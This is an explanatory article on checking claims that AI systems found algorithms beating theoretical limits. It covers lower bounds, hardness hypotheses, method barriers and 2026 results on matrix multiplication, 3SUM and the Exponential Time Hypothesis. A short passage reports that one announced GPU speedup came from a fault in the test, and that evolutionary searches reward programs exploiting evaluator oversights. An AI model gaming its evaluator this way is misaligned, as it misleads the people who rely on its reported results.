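# Checking claims that AI systems discovered algorithms beating known theoretical limits

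## What it means for an algorithm to beat a limit

Algorithm discovery by AI is the use of machine-learning systems to find ways of computing something with fewer resources, such as time or memory, or to prove theorems about the minimum resources a computation needs. Since 2022, companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced a series of such results, which press reports often describe as algorithms that beat a theoretical limit. Some of these reports are right. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved assumptions from which computer scientists had derived many other results. Other reports turned out to be wrong when outsiders examined how the developers had counted or timed the work. Judging these claims first requires defining how an algorithm's use of resources is measured.

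### Cost, growth and a small example

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input to a problem. A sorting algorithm, for example, must correctly sort every list of numbers. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's efficiency by the number of steps it takes, which depends on what counts as a step. They define this with a model of computation, which lists the operations an algorithm may use and how many steps each counts as.

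Take the product of two 2×2 matrices, A and B. The school method computes each of the four entries as a sum of two products (the top right entry is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂), which makes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could manage with fewer than eight, as Quanta Magazine (2021) tells the story, and found a way to do it with seven. His method forms these products:

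- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top right entry of the answer is then m₃ + m₅, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry. The other three entries come from similar sums.

Whether Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices improves on the school method depends on which operations count. Strassen's method uses 7 multiplications and 18 additions and subtractions, while the school method uses 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Strassen's method is better if only multiplications count, but worse if every operation counts equally, because it takes 25 operations instead of 12.

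Counting only multiplications makes sense because of how these methods apply to larger matrices. Cut a big matrix into four blocks and treat each block as if it were a single number. Strassen's formulas still work, because they never assume that xy = yx, which is not generally true for matrices. Such a method is called non-commutative, and Rybin lists this property among the ground rules for a search in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, since it lets a small method work at any size. Each of the seven block products then splits again in the same way. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns take ten rounds of halving, so Strassen's method uses 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, while the school method uses 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. Adding two blocks takes only one addition per entry, and at large sizes that work becomes a small share of the total.

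For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n³ with the school method and as about n^2.807 with Strassen's, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of seven (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*). Computer scientists write such growth rates in big-O notation. A count is O(n^c) if, from some size onward, it stays below a fixed constant times n^c. Because the notation hides the constant, an algorithm with a better growth rate can be slower on every input below some crossover size, which may be enormous.

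### Four things that reports call a limit

The day after OpenAI announced one of its October results, Popular AI (2026) published an article headlined *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* According to the article itself, the "rule" was a conjecture. This mix-up is common because "limit" can mean at least four different things.

A **proved lower bound** is a theorem that every algorithm in a stated model needs at least a certain number of operations. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. Strassen's method uses seven, which is an upper bound, so seven is the minimum in this model. Lower bounds are hard to prove because they must cover every method, including ones nobody has thought of. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) recounts that for large matrices,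 decades of work had produced only lower bounds of a constant times n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², until OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the true power is 9/4.

A **hardness hypothesis** is an unproved assumption that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some rate. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. It can be solved in O(n²) time, and researchers widely assumed that no algorithm could achieve a smaller exponent. Bill Gasarch sets out the grounds for that belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and they amount to little more than many people having tried and failed. In October 2026 Anthropic obtained an algorithm that runs in O(n^1.9992). For a million integers, n^1.9992 is only about one percent smaller than n², before any constant factors, but the hypothesis is false because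 it ruled out every smaller exponent.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT, was refuted in the same month. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The refutation also doesn't speed up any real computation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation paper's parameters that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

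A **method barrier** is a proof that one family of techniques cannot get below some cost. It does not rule out doing better with other techniques. For years, the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms all came from analysing higher and higher powers of an identity due to Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) proved that this approach could never reach O(n^2.3725), and that a wide class of variants could never reach O(n^2.3078). In 2026, OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 2.25 by starting from the cost of multiplying polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reached the same exponent with an explicit identity and block recursion like Strassen's. The 2014 theorem is still correct because it does not cover these methods.

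A **best known result** is the most efficient method anyone has found so far. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. For complex numbers, that was the record among non-commutative methods until 2025, when a Google DeepMind system found one that uses 48. Nobody had proved that 49 were necessary, so the new method beat a record without contradicting any theorem.

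The term "lower bound" can mislead when the goal is to make something as large as possible, because a record is then a lower bound on the maximum. Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reports "a new lower bound in 11 dimensions" for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The new bound, 593, comes from a construction that someone may later improve on.

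### How the searches work

Most systems behind these reports use the same loop. The system proposes a candidate, a program called an evaluator scores it, and the good candidates shape the next round of proposals. The systems differ in the kind of candidate they propose and in how a good score affects later proposals.

In reinforcement learning, the search for an algorithm is a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) started from a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, that encodes a matrix multiplication problem. Each move subtracted a piece corresponding to one multiplication, and the game ended when only zeros remained, so a shorter game meant an algorithm with fewer multiplications. Training made the player more likely to choose moves that had led to short games. The company's AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game in which each move added one processor instruction to a sorting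 routine.

Systems built on language models rewrite ordinary code instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-documented example, the system that found the 48-multiplication method. The user supplies a starting program, which can be as crude as functions that return constants, and marks the parts open to change. The user also supplies an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, higher being better. In a search for large graphs with some property, for instance, the function has the candidate build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. From there the loop runs by itself:

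1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration.
2. A prompt sampler combines them with instructions, and usually with their earlier scores, into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. Evaluators run the child, often on small tests first and on harder ones only if it does well.
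6. The child goes into the database with its scores, and an evolutionary algorithm picks from there the programs for later prompts.

The program that an AI system evolves may not be the algorithm reported as its discovery. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search procedure through 15 successive changes, and that procedure then found the multiplication methods. The earlier FunSearch (2023) evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model responses, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files and needs thousands.

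An evolutionary search for algorithms depends on its evaluation function. If the function overlooks a case, programs that exploit the oversight score well and are used to generate new programs. Most searches don't improve on the best known result. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 open mathematical problems, matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

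Some models write mathematical proofs instead of programs that can be run. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's August 2026 description of its workflow for ten open problems. An internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument for Lean, software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Lean accepts or rejects a proof rather than scoring it. The success rate is again low. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that this was under 10 percent of the problems the company had given its system.

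Proof-writing models can also reach results that a search over programs cannot. Program search yields upper bounds, because a program that does the job in fewer steps shows that fewer steps are enough. But failed candidates, however many, don't show that fewer steps are impossible, so a lower bound needs a proof. In November 2026, a model produced one for matrix multiplication.

### Why a correct lower bound cannot fall

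A lower bound is a claim that every algorithm in a given model needs at least a certain amount of some resource, such as time or memory. An algorithm in that model that used less would disprove the claim, so if the bound has been correctly proved, no search, however powerful, can find one. When a report claims that an algorithm has beaten a known limit, at least one of six things must have happened.

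1. The limit was not a theorem. It was a hypothesis, a record, or a barrier for one family of methods. The 3SUM result belongs here, and so does the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.
2. The cost or the problem differs. The new algorithm may use an operation that the original model forbids, or leave some work uncounted, or solve a special case. AlphaTensor improved on Strassen for 4×4 matrices only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, and the record for ordinary numbers stood.
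3. The algorithm is wrong on some inputs. A sorting routine might order every list in the test set and still lose an item when two are equal.
4. The measurement is wrong. This is what lay behind the speedups for graphics-processor code that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025.
5. The baseline was weak, or the result was already known. The new method beats the one its developers chose for comparison, while an older method does as well or better.
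6. The proof of the limit contains an error, or people have misread it. The usual misreading drops a condition. "Sorting needs about n log n steps" is a theorem about algorithms that learn the order only by comparing items two at a time, and methods that read the digits of the numbers are not bound by it.

These can occur together. A 4×4 method can beat a record that was never proved optimal and also get part of its advantage from the kind of numbers it allows. Only an error in the proof would overturn established theory, and none of the results listed below revealed one.

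### The main reports, 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: AlphaTensor multiplies 4×4 matrices in binary arithmetic with fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.
- June 2023: AlphaDev finds shorter sorting routines for a few items.
- December 2023: FunSearch pairs a language model with an evaluator and finds new mathematical constructions.
- February 2025: Sakana AI announces large speedups for GPU routines, which turn out to come from a fault in the test.
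- May 2025: AlphaEvolve finds the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 complex matrices.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases its 722 manuscripts, among them a proof that matrix multiplication takes at most n^(2.25+ε) operations, for any ε above zero.
- October 2026: Anthropic obtains the 3SUM algorithm and an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where researchers had assumed that no power below 3 was possible.
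- 26 October 2026: OpenAI announces its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic follows with a paper of its own.
- 24 November 2026: OpenAI proves the matching lower bound for matrix multiplication, which fixes the exponent at exactly 9/4.

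## What a proved lower bound forbids

Because a lower bound covers every algorithm in its model, its proof has to start from something all of them share. For sorting, this is the number of different sequences of comparison results an algorithm can receive. For multiplying matrices, it is the number of independent expressions an algorithm must produce, although finding the true growth rate takes far more than that.

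### Counting the answers

Suppose a sorting algorithm can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time to see which is smaller. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons produce at most 2^k different series of results. The algorithm rearranges the list in the same way whenever it gets the same series. Five different items can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order needs its own rearrangement. Six comparisons allow only 64 series, so at least two starting orders would get the same rearrangement, and one would come out wrong. Sorting five items therefore takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case.

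Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. The first two compare a with b and c with d, and the third compares the larger items of the two pairs. If b and d are the larger items and d is larger than b, then a < b < d and c < d. Two more comparisons place the fifth item, e, among a, b and d, starting with b. At most three items other than c are now below d, so two more comparisons place c.

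The counting bound for sorting can be lower than the true minimum. For 12 items it gives 29 comparisons, but Mark Wells found in 1965, with an exhaustive computer search, that 30 are necessary. For large n the bound is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n, or about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items. Averaging over all starting orders lowers the bound only slightly, to log₂ of the number of orders (6.91 for five items). An algorithm can still use far fewer comparisons on special inputs. For example, one that first checks whether the list is already in order needs only n − 1 comparisons when it is.

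The n log n bound doesn't apply to radix sort, which never compares two items. To sort a million different six-digit numbers, radix sort deals them into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each digit up to the first. Numbers within a pile keep their order, so the list is sorted after six passes, or six million placements. The same counting argument applies to these placements, but each has ten possible outcomes instead of two, so the minimum drops to about 5.6 million. With a thousand piles, two passes are enough. A report that a program sorts any million numbers with fewer than 18 million comparisons must be wrong, but a report that it takes fewer than 18 million steps may well be right.

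### Counting multiplications

The product of two n×n matrices has n² entries. A non-commutative method with r multiplications computes each entry as a sum of multiples of the same r products. No entry is a sum of multiples of the others, so r must be at least n².

For 2×2 matrices this gives a lower bound of only four multiplications. The 1971 proofs by Winograd and by John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr that seven are necessary required a closer look at the products themselves. A common technique for such proofs is substitution, which replaces some entries of the first matrix with combinations of the others, chosen so that several products become zero. The total is then at least the number of products that became zero plus the number of multiplications the remaining problem still needs.

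Approximation does not reduce the number of multiplications needed for 2×2 matrices either. Approximate methods give slightly wrong answers whose error can be made as small as one likes, and for larger matrices they sometimes need fewer multiplications than exact methods. Karppa and Kaski's *Probabilistic Tensors and Opportunistic Boolean Matrix Multiplication* gives the minimum for 2×2 matrices as seven for both exact and approximate methods.

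Bläser extended this kind of argument to larger matrices over any field, meaning a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the complex numbers or binary arithmetic. His 1999 bound is 2.5n² − 3n multiplications, or 28 for 4×4 matrices. His 2003 bound, 2n² + n − 2, is stronger at small sizes and gives 19 for 3×3 and 34 for 4×4. Both bounds grow as n², so neither rules out an exponent of 2.

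### How the exponent came down to 9/4

The matrix multiplication exponent cannot be below 2, because just writing the answer takes about n² time (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Many researchers believed that 2 was the true value, largely on grounds of taste. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine in 2021. Complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he heard colleagues express extreme confidence in it over the decades but saw no strong argument either way.

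Most of the progress came from the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. It takes an object that is easy to compute, raises it to a high power and extracts large matrix products from the result. The upper bounds below come mainly from the list in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

| Date | Exponent at most | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
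| 1986 | 2.48 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2010 | 2.3736 | Stothers |
| 2012 | 2.3728642 | Vassilevska Williams |
| 2020 | 2.3728596 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman, Duan and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

DeepMind's optimizer refined the laser method and gained less than 0.0002. OpenAI's model started from polynomials instead. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, because one can evaluate both at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and reconstruct the product from the results.

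A small case shows how polynomials help with matrices. Multiplying f₀ + f₁t by g₀ + g₁t + g₂t² + g₃t³ takes five multiplications, and the five coefficients of the product are

- f₀g₀
- f₁g₀ + f₀g₁
- f₀g₂ + f₁g₁
- f₀g₃ + f₁g₂
- f₁g₃

If we multiply g₁ and g₂ by a small ε and the third coefficient by 1/ε, then as ε goes to zero, f₀g₁ and f₁g₂ disappear from the second and fourth lines, while the third line stays the same. That leaves the four products of f₀ and f₁ with g₀ and g₃, which form a column multiplied by a row, and the dot product f₀g₂ + f₁g₁. Both are small matrix products, and computed separately they would take six multiplications instead of five. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026), this one saving is enough to bring the exponent below 2.695.

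Longer polynomials save more. In the general version, multiplying two matrices with a⁸ rows takes (2a − 1)^18 multiplications, apart from factors too small to affect the exponent. The exponent is therefore 18 log(2a − 1) / (8 log a), which slowly approaches 18/8 = 9/4 as a grows. By this formula, a has to reach about 390,000 before the exponent falls below the August record, and the matrices then have more than 10⁴⁴ rows. OpenAI's own 13-page proof is non-constructive and contains no algorithm to run. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, it offers "no competitive finite matrix size".

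OpenAI's October theorem covered only the complex numbers. Within three weeks, Houxi Lü extended its key step to other number systems, Amanov and colleagues proved the 9/4 bound over every field, and Pass turned the result into an explicit method. Shpilka (2026) gave another explicit method on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

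### Which barriers stood in the way

The 2014 theorem about the Coppersmith–Winograd identity did not apply to polynomials, but a broader barrier might have. Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam proved it in 2021 for any method that extracts matrix products from powers of a fixed object. Building the object takes some number of multiplications, and some number of independent multiplications can be extracted from it. If the second number is smaller, some multiplications are lost, and raising the object to a power does not recover them. The exponent from such a method is at least twice the logarithm of the first number divided by the logarithm of the second, with both numbers measured over high powers of the object.

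Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes at most 2*a* − 1 multiplications and can be used to carry out at least *a*. With *a* = 1,000, the ratio of the logarithms of these two counts is at most 1.10, so this barrier rules out no exponent above 2.2. As *a* grows, the ratio approaches 1 and the barrier falls to 2, a bound that was already known. The barrier therefore doesn't rule out the 9/4 algorithm.

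Amanov and colleagues then proved that no combination of the same steps can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Their proof assigns a number to every object that the steps can produce. The number is r for a list of r independent multiplications and n^(9/4) for the n×n matrix product, and none of the permitted steps can increase it. Reaching the matrix product from r multiplications by these steps therefore requires r ≥ n^(9/4).

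This is a method barrier, since a step outside the list might increase the number. Under Strassen's theory from the 1980s, it would become a lower bound if no legitimate step could increase the number, because the true exponent is the largest value given by any assignment that meets this condition. Amanov and colleagues did not know whether their assignment met it, but noted that if it did, the exponent would be exactly 9/4.

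### The lower bound of 24 November

About a month later OpenAI released a 111-page preprint proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication exceeds 2. The theorem also gives a bound for every fixed matrix size. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), an arithmetic circuit with gates +, −, × and ÷ needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplication or division gates to multiply two n×n matrices, over any field. The bound doesn't count additions or subtractions. Aaronson had expected that proving the exponent exceeds 2 would not be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

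Maier explains the argument, which is a proof by contradiction. It uses element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. One way to solve the problem is to sort the list and compare neighbours. If the list has 2^w words of 2w bits each (about a million 40-bit words when w = 20), a good sorting circuit does this with roughly w gates per input bit.

The preprint first proves that, for some constant η > 0 and all large enough w, any circuit's cost per input bit is at least about w^η. This holds even if the circuit tests many lists at once and shares work between them. The proof works with tensor networks, a more general kind of circuit in which each node touches at most three bits.

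Suppose an algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. The preprint shows how to use it to compress a network that tests distinctness into one with a lower cost per bit, and then to compress the result again. After enough rounds, the cost per bit would fall below w^η, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

The number 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression. A matrix product involves three matrices, the two inputs and the answer, and each of its three indices links two of them. The row index links the first input to the answer, the column index links the second input to the answer, and the summed index links the two inputs. The preprint places the matrices at points in a space and gives each index a weight per bit equal to the distance between the two matrices it links. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026)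 gives the decisive case, in which the points are the tips of a tripod with three arms of length 1. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the three indices together have weight 6 per bit. Each independent multiplication uses one entry from each matrix, so a list of r multiplications amounts to an index shared by all three matrices, which has weight 8/3 per bit. The total weight of the matrix product cannot exceed that of the multiplications used to compute it, so 6 log n ≤ (8/3) log r, and r is at least n^(9/4).

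*Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also determined the exponent for rectangular matrices. Some shapes have no overhead in the exponent. For example, multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix produces n⁴ entries, and the exponent is 4.

The theorem concerns arithmetic on whole numbers or other field elements, treated as indivisible. Bill Gasarch points out on Computational Complexity that nobody has proved such a bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. A trick with digits shows the difference. To compute 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, pack the pairs into two larger numbers, 503 and 204. Their product is 102,612, or 10|26|12 in groups of two digits, and the middle group is the answer. One multiplication has replaced two, and with enough digits one can replace n. The whole matrix product then takes n² multiplications, which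 for more than 16 rows is fewer than the theorem's lower bound of n^(9/4)/2. This does not contradict the theorem, because reading digits out of the middle of a number is not one of the four permitted operations. The multiplications also act on numbers about n times as long, so the trick saves nothing when the length of the numbers is counted.

### The circuit bound inside the proof

The result on element distinctness is a major theorem. For fifty years, the best lower bounds on general Boolean circuits for any specific problem in NP were small constant multiples of the input length n, the largest being about 3.1n. In November 2026, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* gave a bound of about 2.43n for one of the most studied problems in the field. OpenAI's bound is n times a power of log n, which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of n.

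OpenAI did not draw attention to this. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing an article in New Scientist, that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the preprint. Zamir described the preprint as "poorly written, long and obfuscated" but was confident that the bound was correct. Zhou, who credits a Boolean version to Weis, has since extended the bound to certain encodings of SAT.

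The bound for Boolean circuits follows because an ordinary circuit translates into a tensor network with only linear overhead. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) proved this translation in Lean. The audit also notes that the proof gives no numerical value for η and applies only once w is large enough. It therefore rules out nothing definite for a list of any particular size. The matrix theorem is more concrete because its bound of n^(9/4)/2 holds from n = 2 onward, but the Lean proof covers only the exponent, not that fixed-size bound.

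### A test for matrix multiplication schemes

The exponent 9/4 also gives a quick check on any new scheme. A non-commutative n×n method with r multiplications, applied recursively to blocks, gives an exponent of log_n r, so r must be at least n^(9/4). For 4×4 matrices, n^(9/4) is about 22.6, so a scheme with 22 multiplications is impossible.

The test is weak at small sizes. For 4×4 matrices, Bläser's two formulas already give lower bounds of 28 and 34 multiplications, while the best known scheme uses 48, which gives an exponent of about 2.79. The new test gives a stronger bound than the 2.5n² − 3n formula only from n = 34 onward.

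The theorem's own bound, n^(9/4)/2, is half as large because it also covers methods that use division or the rule xy = yx. A classical conversion turns any such method with L multiplications and divisions into a non-commutative scheme with at most 2L multiplications, which would account for the factor of two.

The minimum number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices is between 34 and 48, and neither bound is easy to improve. For 3×3 matrices, Bläser proved a lower bound of 19, and a scheme that Julian Laderman found in 1976 uses 23. Ruling out 22 by brute force, even in binary arithmetic, would require considering every set of 22 products. Each product has 27 coefficients, nine for each input matrix and nine for its place in the answer, so there are 2^594 combinations before removing duplicates. Over the complex numbers, the coefficients can take infinitely many values. Substitution arguments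 avoid this enumeration, but each substitution discards part of the problem, and no one has found a sequence of them that proves a bound close to what the known schemes achieve.

A claim to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 47 multiplications would be plausible, and verifying it would mean checking the scheme, but a claim to do it with 30 would contradict a theorem.

### A bound with a condition: the Fourier transform

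The discrete Fourier transform turns N numbers into N others, each a sum of all the inputs with complex weights of absolute value 1. Computing the sums separately takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), known since the 1960s, takes about N log N. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor if each step combines two earlier values x and y into αx + βy, where the absolute values of α and β stay below some fixed constant c.

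Each value in the computation is a weighted sum of the N inputs, so it can be written as a row of N weights. Any N rows form a square matrix whose determinant gives the volume of an N-dimensional box. The proof tracks the largest such volume. It starts at 1, when the only rows are the inputs, and each step can multiply it by at most 2c. The finished transform has volume N^(N/2), so computing it takes at least N log₂ N / (2 log₂ 2c) steps. For N = 1,024 and c = 1, the bound is 5,120 steps, and the FFT takes 10,240.

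Many descriptions of this theorem omit the condition, which makes the FFT look unbeatable. OpenAI's October release included a paper listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "Exact Fourier transforms below n log n", which lowered the exponent on the logarithm only slightly, to just below 1. Aaronson reports that a further preprint, on 24 November, proved matching upper and lower bounds of N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) on the number of linear gates needed, where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows.

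Morgenstern's theorem still holds and constrains the new circuits. If their gates combine two values each, as in his model, a circuit with so few gates can exist only if some coefficients grow with N. The growth can be slow. Ignoring the o(1), the formula requires a coefficient of only about 16 for N = 2^100.

A circuit might also use large coefficients in only a small part of its computation. Dividing the whole transform by √N reduces its volume to 1, so Morgenstern's argument gives no bound. Multiplying the outputs by √N at the end then recovers the original transform in N steps. Such circuits may not be useful, because large coefficients can magnify rounding errors, and a computer that stores a fixed number of digits would need extra precision to compensate.

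### Questions to ask of a bound

Before deciding that a new algorithm has beaten a bound, or that it cannot have, one has to match the two on five points.

- Is it the same problem? Exact and approximate multiplication can have different minimums. For 3×3 matrices Alexey Smirnov found an approximate method with 20 multiplications, three fewer than Laderman's exact one.
- Are the inputs the same? AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method for 4×4 binary matrices does not improve on the 48 for complex numbers.
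- Are the same operations allowed? An additional operation may or may not matter. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the matrix exponent over infinite fields, while reading digits changes the count completely.
- Is the same resource being charged? Suppose one wants the dot product of a and b multiplied by the dot product of c and d, where each vector has 1,000 entries. Written as a sum of products of four entries, this needs a million terms, and that is a theorem about the number of terms. A program that computes each dot product once and multiplies the results makes 2,001 multiplications. Zhou traces the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly to this kind of reuse.
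- Does the bound hold for the worst case or for an average, and must the answer always be right? Karppa and Kaski showed that if a method may choose its steps at random and sometimes fail, the cost of the 2×2 product can fall below seven.

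## Limits that were only hypotheses

The matrix multiplication exponent is unusual because both its upper and lower bounds have proofs. For most problems, the best proved lower bound is far below the running time of the best algorithm. Because of this gap, researchers use conditional lower bounds, which have the form "if problem A is hard, then problem B is hard too". In October 2026, AI models refuted three of the hardness assumptions that researchers had most often made about A.

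### How a conditional lower bound works

A reduction links A to B. It is a fast procedure that turns any input for A into an input for B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would therefore give a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, B can't have one either.

3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, reduces to the problem of deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line. The reduction replaces each number x with the point (x, x³), so the list −5, −2, 1, 4 becomes (−5, −125), (−2, −8), (1, 1), (4, 64). The line from (−5, −125) to (1, 1) has slope 126/6 = 21, and the line from (1, 1) to (4, 64) has slope 63/3 = 21, so these three points are on one line, and −5 + 1 + 4 = 0. In general, the slope from a to b is a² + ab + b², and the slope from b to c is b² + bc + c². Their difference is (a − c)(a + b + c), which for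 three different numbers is zero only if they add up to zero.

Cubing a million numbers takes a few million steps, negligible next to the 10¹² steps of an n² algorithm. An algorithm that found three points on a line in n^1.9 time would therefore solve 3SUM in n^1.9 time. While researchers believed that 3SUM needs about n² steps, they had reason to believe that finding three points on a line does too.

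Anthropic's O(n^1.9992) algorithm for 3SUM removed that reason without speeding up the search for three points on a line. An algorithm for 3SUM handles only points on the curve y = x³, while the general problem allows points anywhere. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) that the fastest known method for the general problem still takes O(n²) time. The algorithm does speed up a special case, in which all the points lie on the horizontal lines y = 0, 1 and 2 and the question is whether a non-horizontal line passes through three of them. This case and 3SUM can be reduced to each other, so any speedup for 3SUM carries over.

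### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or not y or z". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer reduced this to about 1.618ⁿ in 1985, and later algorithms reached about 1.31ⁿ.

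Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this progress must stop somewhere above 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong form, SETH, is that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT, where clauses may have up to k entries, has no algorithm running in 2^((1−ε)n) time. This would mean that for long clauses, no algorithm does much better than exhaustive search. Vyas and Williams, in *On Super Strong ETH*, say both hypotheses arose because researchers could not find faster algorithms.

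Many other bounds rested on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH). In a network of n points, a clique is a set of points all linked to each other. Under ETH, finding the largest clique takes time exponential in n, and finding a clique of a given size k takes n^k time, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Under SETH, deciding whether some pair among n long binary vectors has no position where both contain a 1 takes about n² time.

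On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), multiplied by a power of the formula's size. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any constant c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH, which implies ETH.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it reaches one half at n = 2^256 and one tenth at about n = 2^20,000. Even under that generous assumption, the new algorithm would not beat the older 1.31ⁿ algorithms until n reached about 2^550.

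### How the algorithm works

OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Counting turns the problem into arithmetic. If a formula with 20 variables splits into two halves with no variables in common, one can count the solutions of each half by checking about 1,000 assignments, then multiply the two counts, instead of checking about a million assignments. In hard formulas the parts are linked, and the algorithm has to account for the links.

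Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) quotes Kintali's abstract, which lists four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

Sparsification reduces the number of clauses. A 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables can have more than a billion clauses. If a hundred of them contain x, then either x is true and all hundred are satisfied, or x is false and all hundred get shorter. For a formula with n variables and any chosen ε > 0, repeating this kind of split yields at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with at most a constant multiple of n clauses.

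The next step ensures that each variable occurs only a few times. A variable x that occurs 50 times becomes 50 variables, with extra clauses that force them to be equal (x₁ implies x₂, x₂ implies x₃, and so on back to x₁). Because sparsification has left few clauses, the number of variables grows only by a constant factor.

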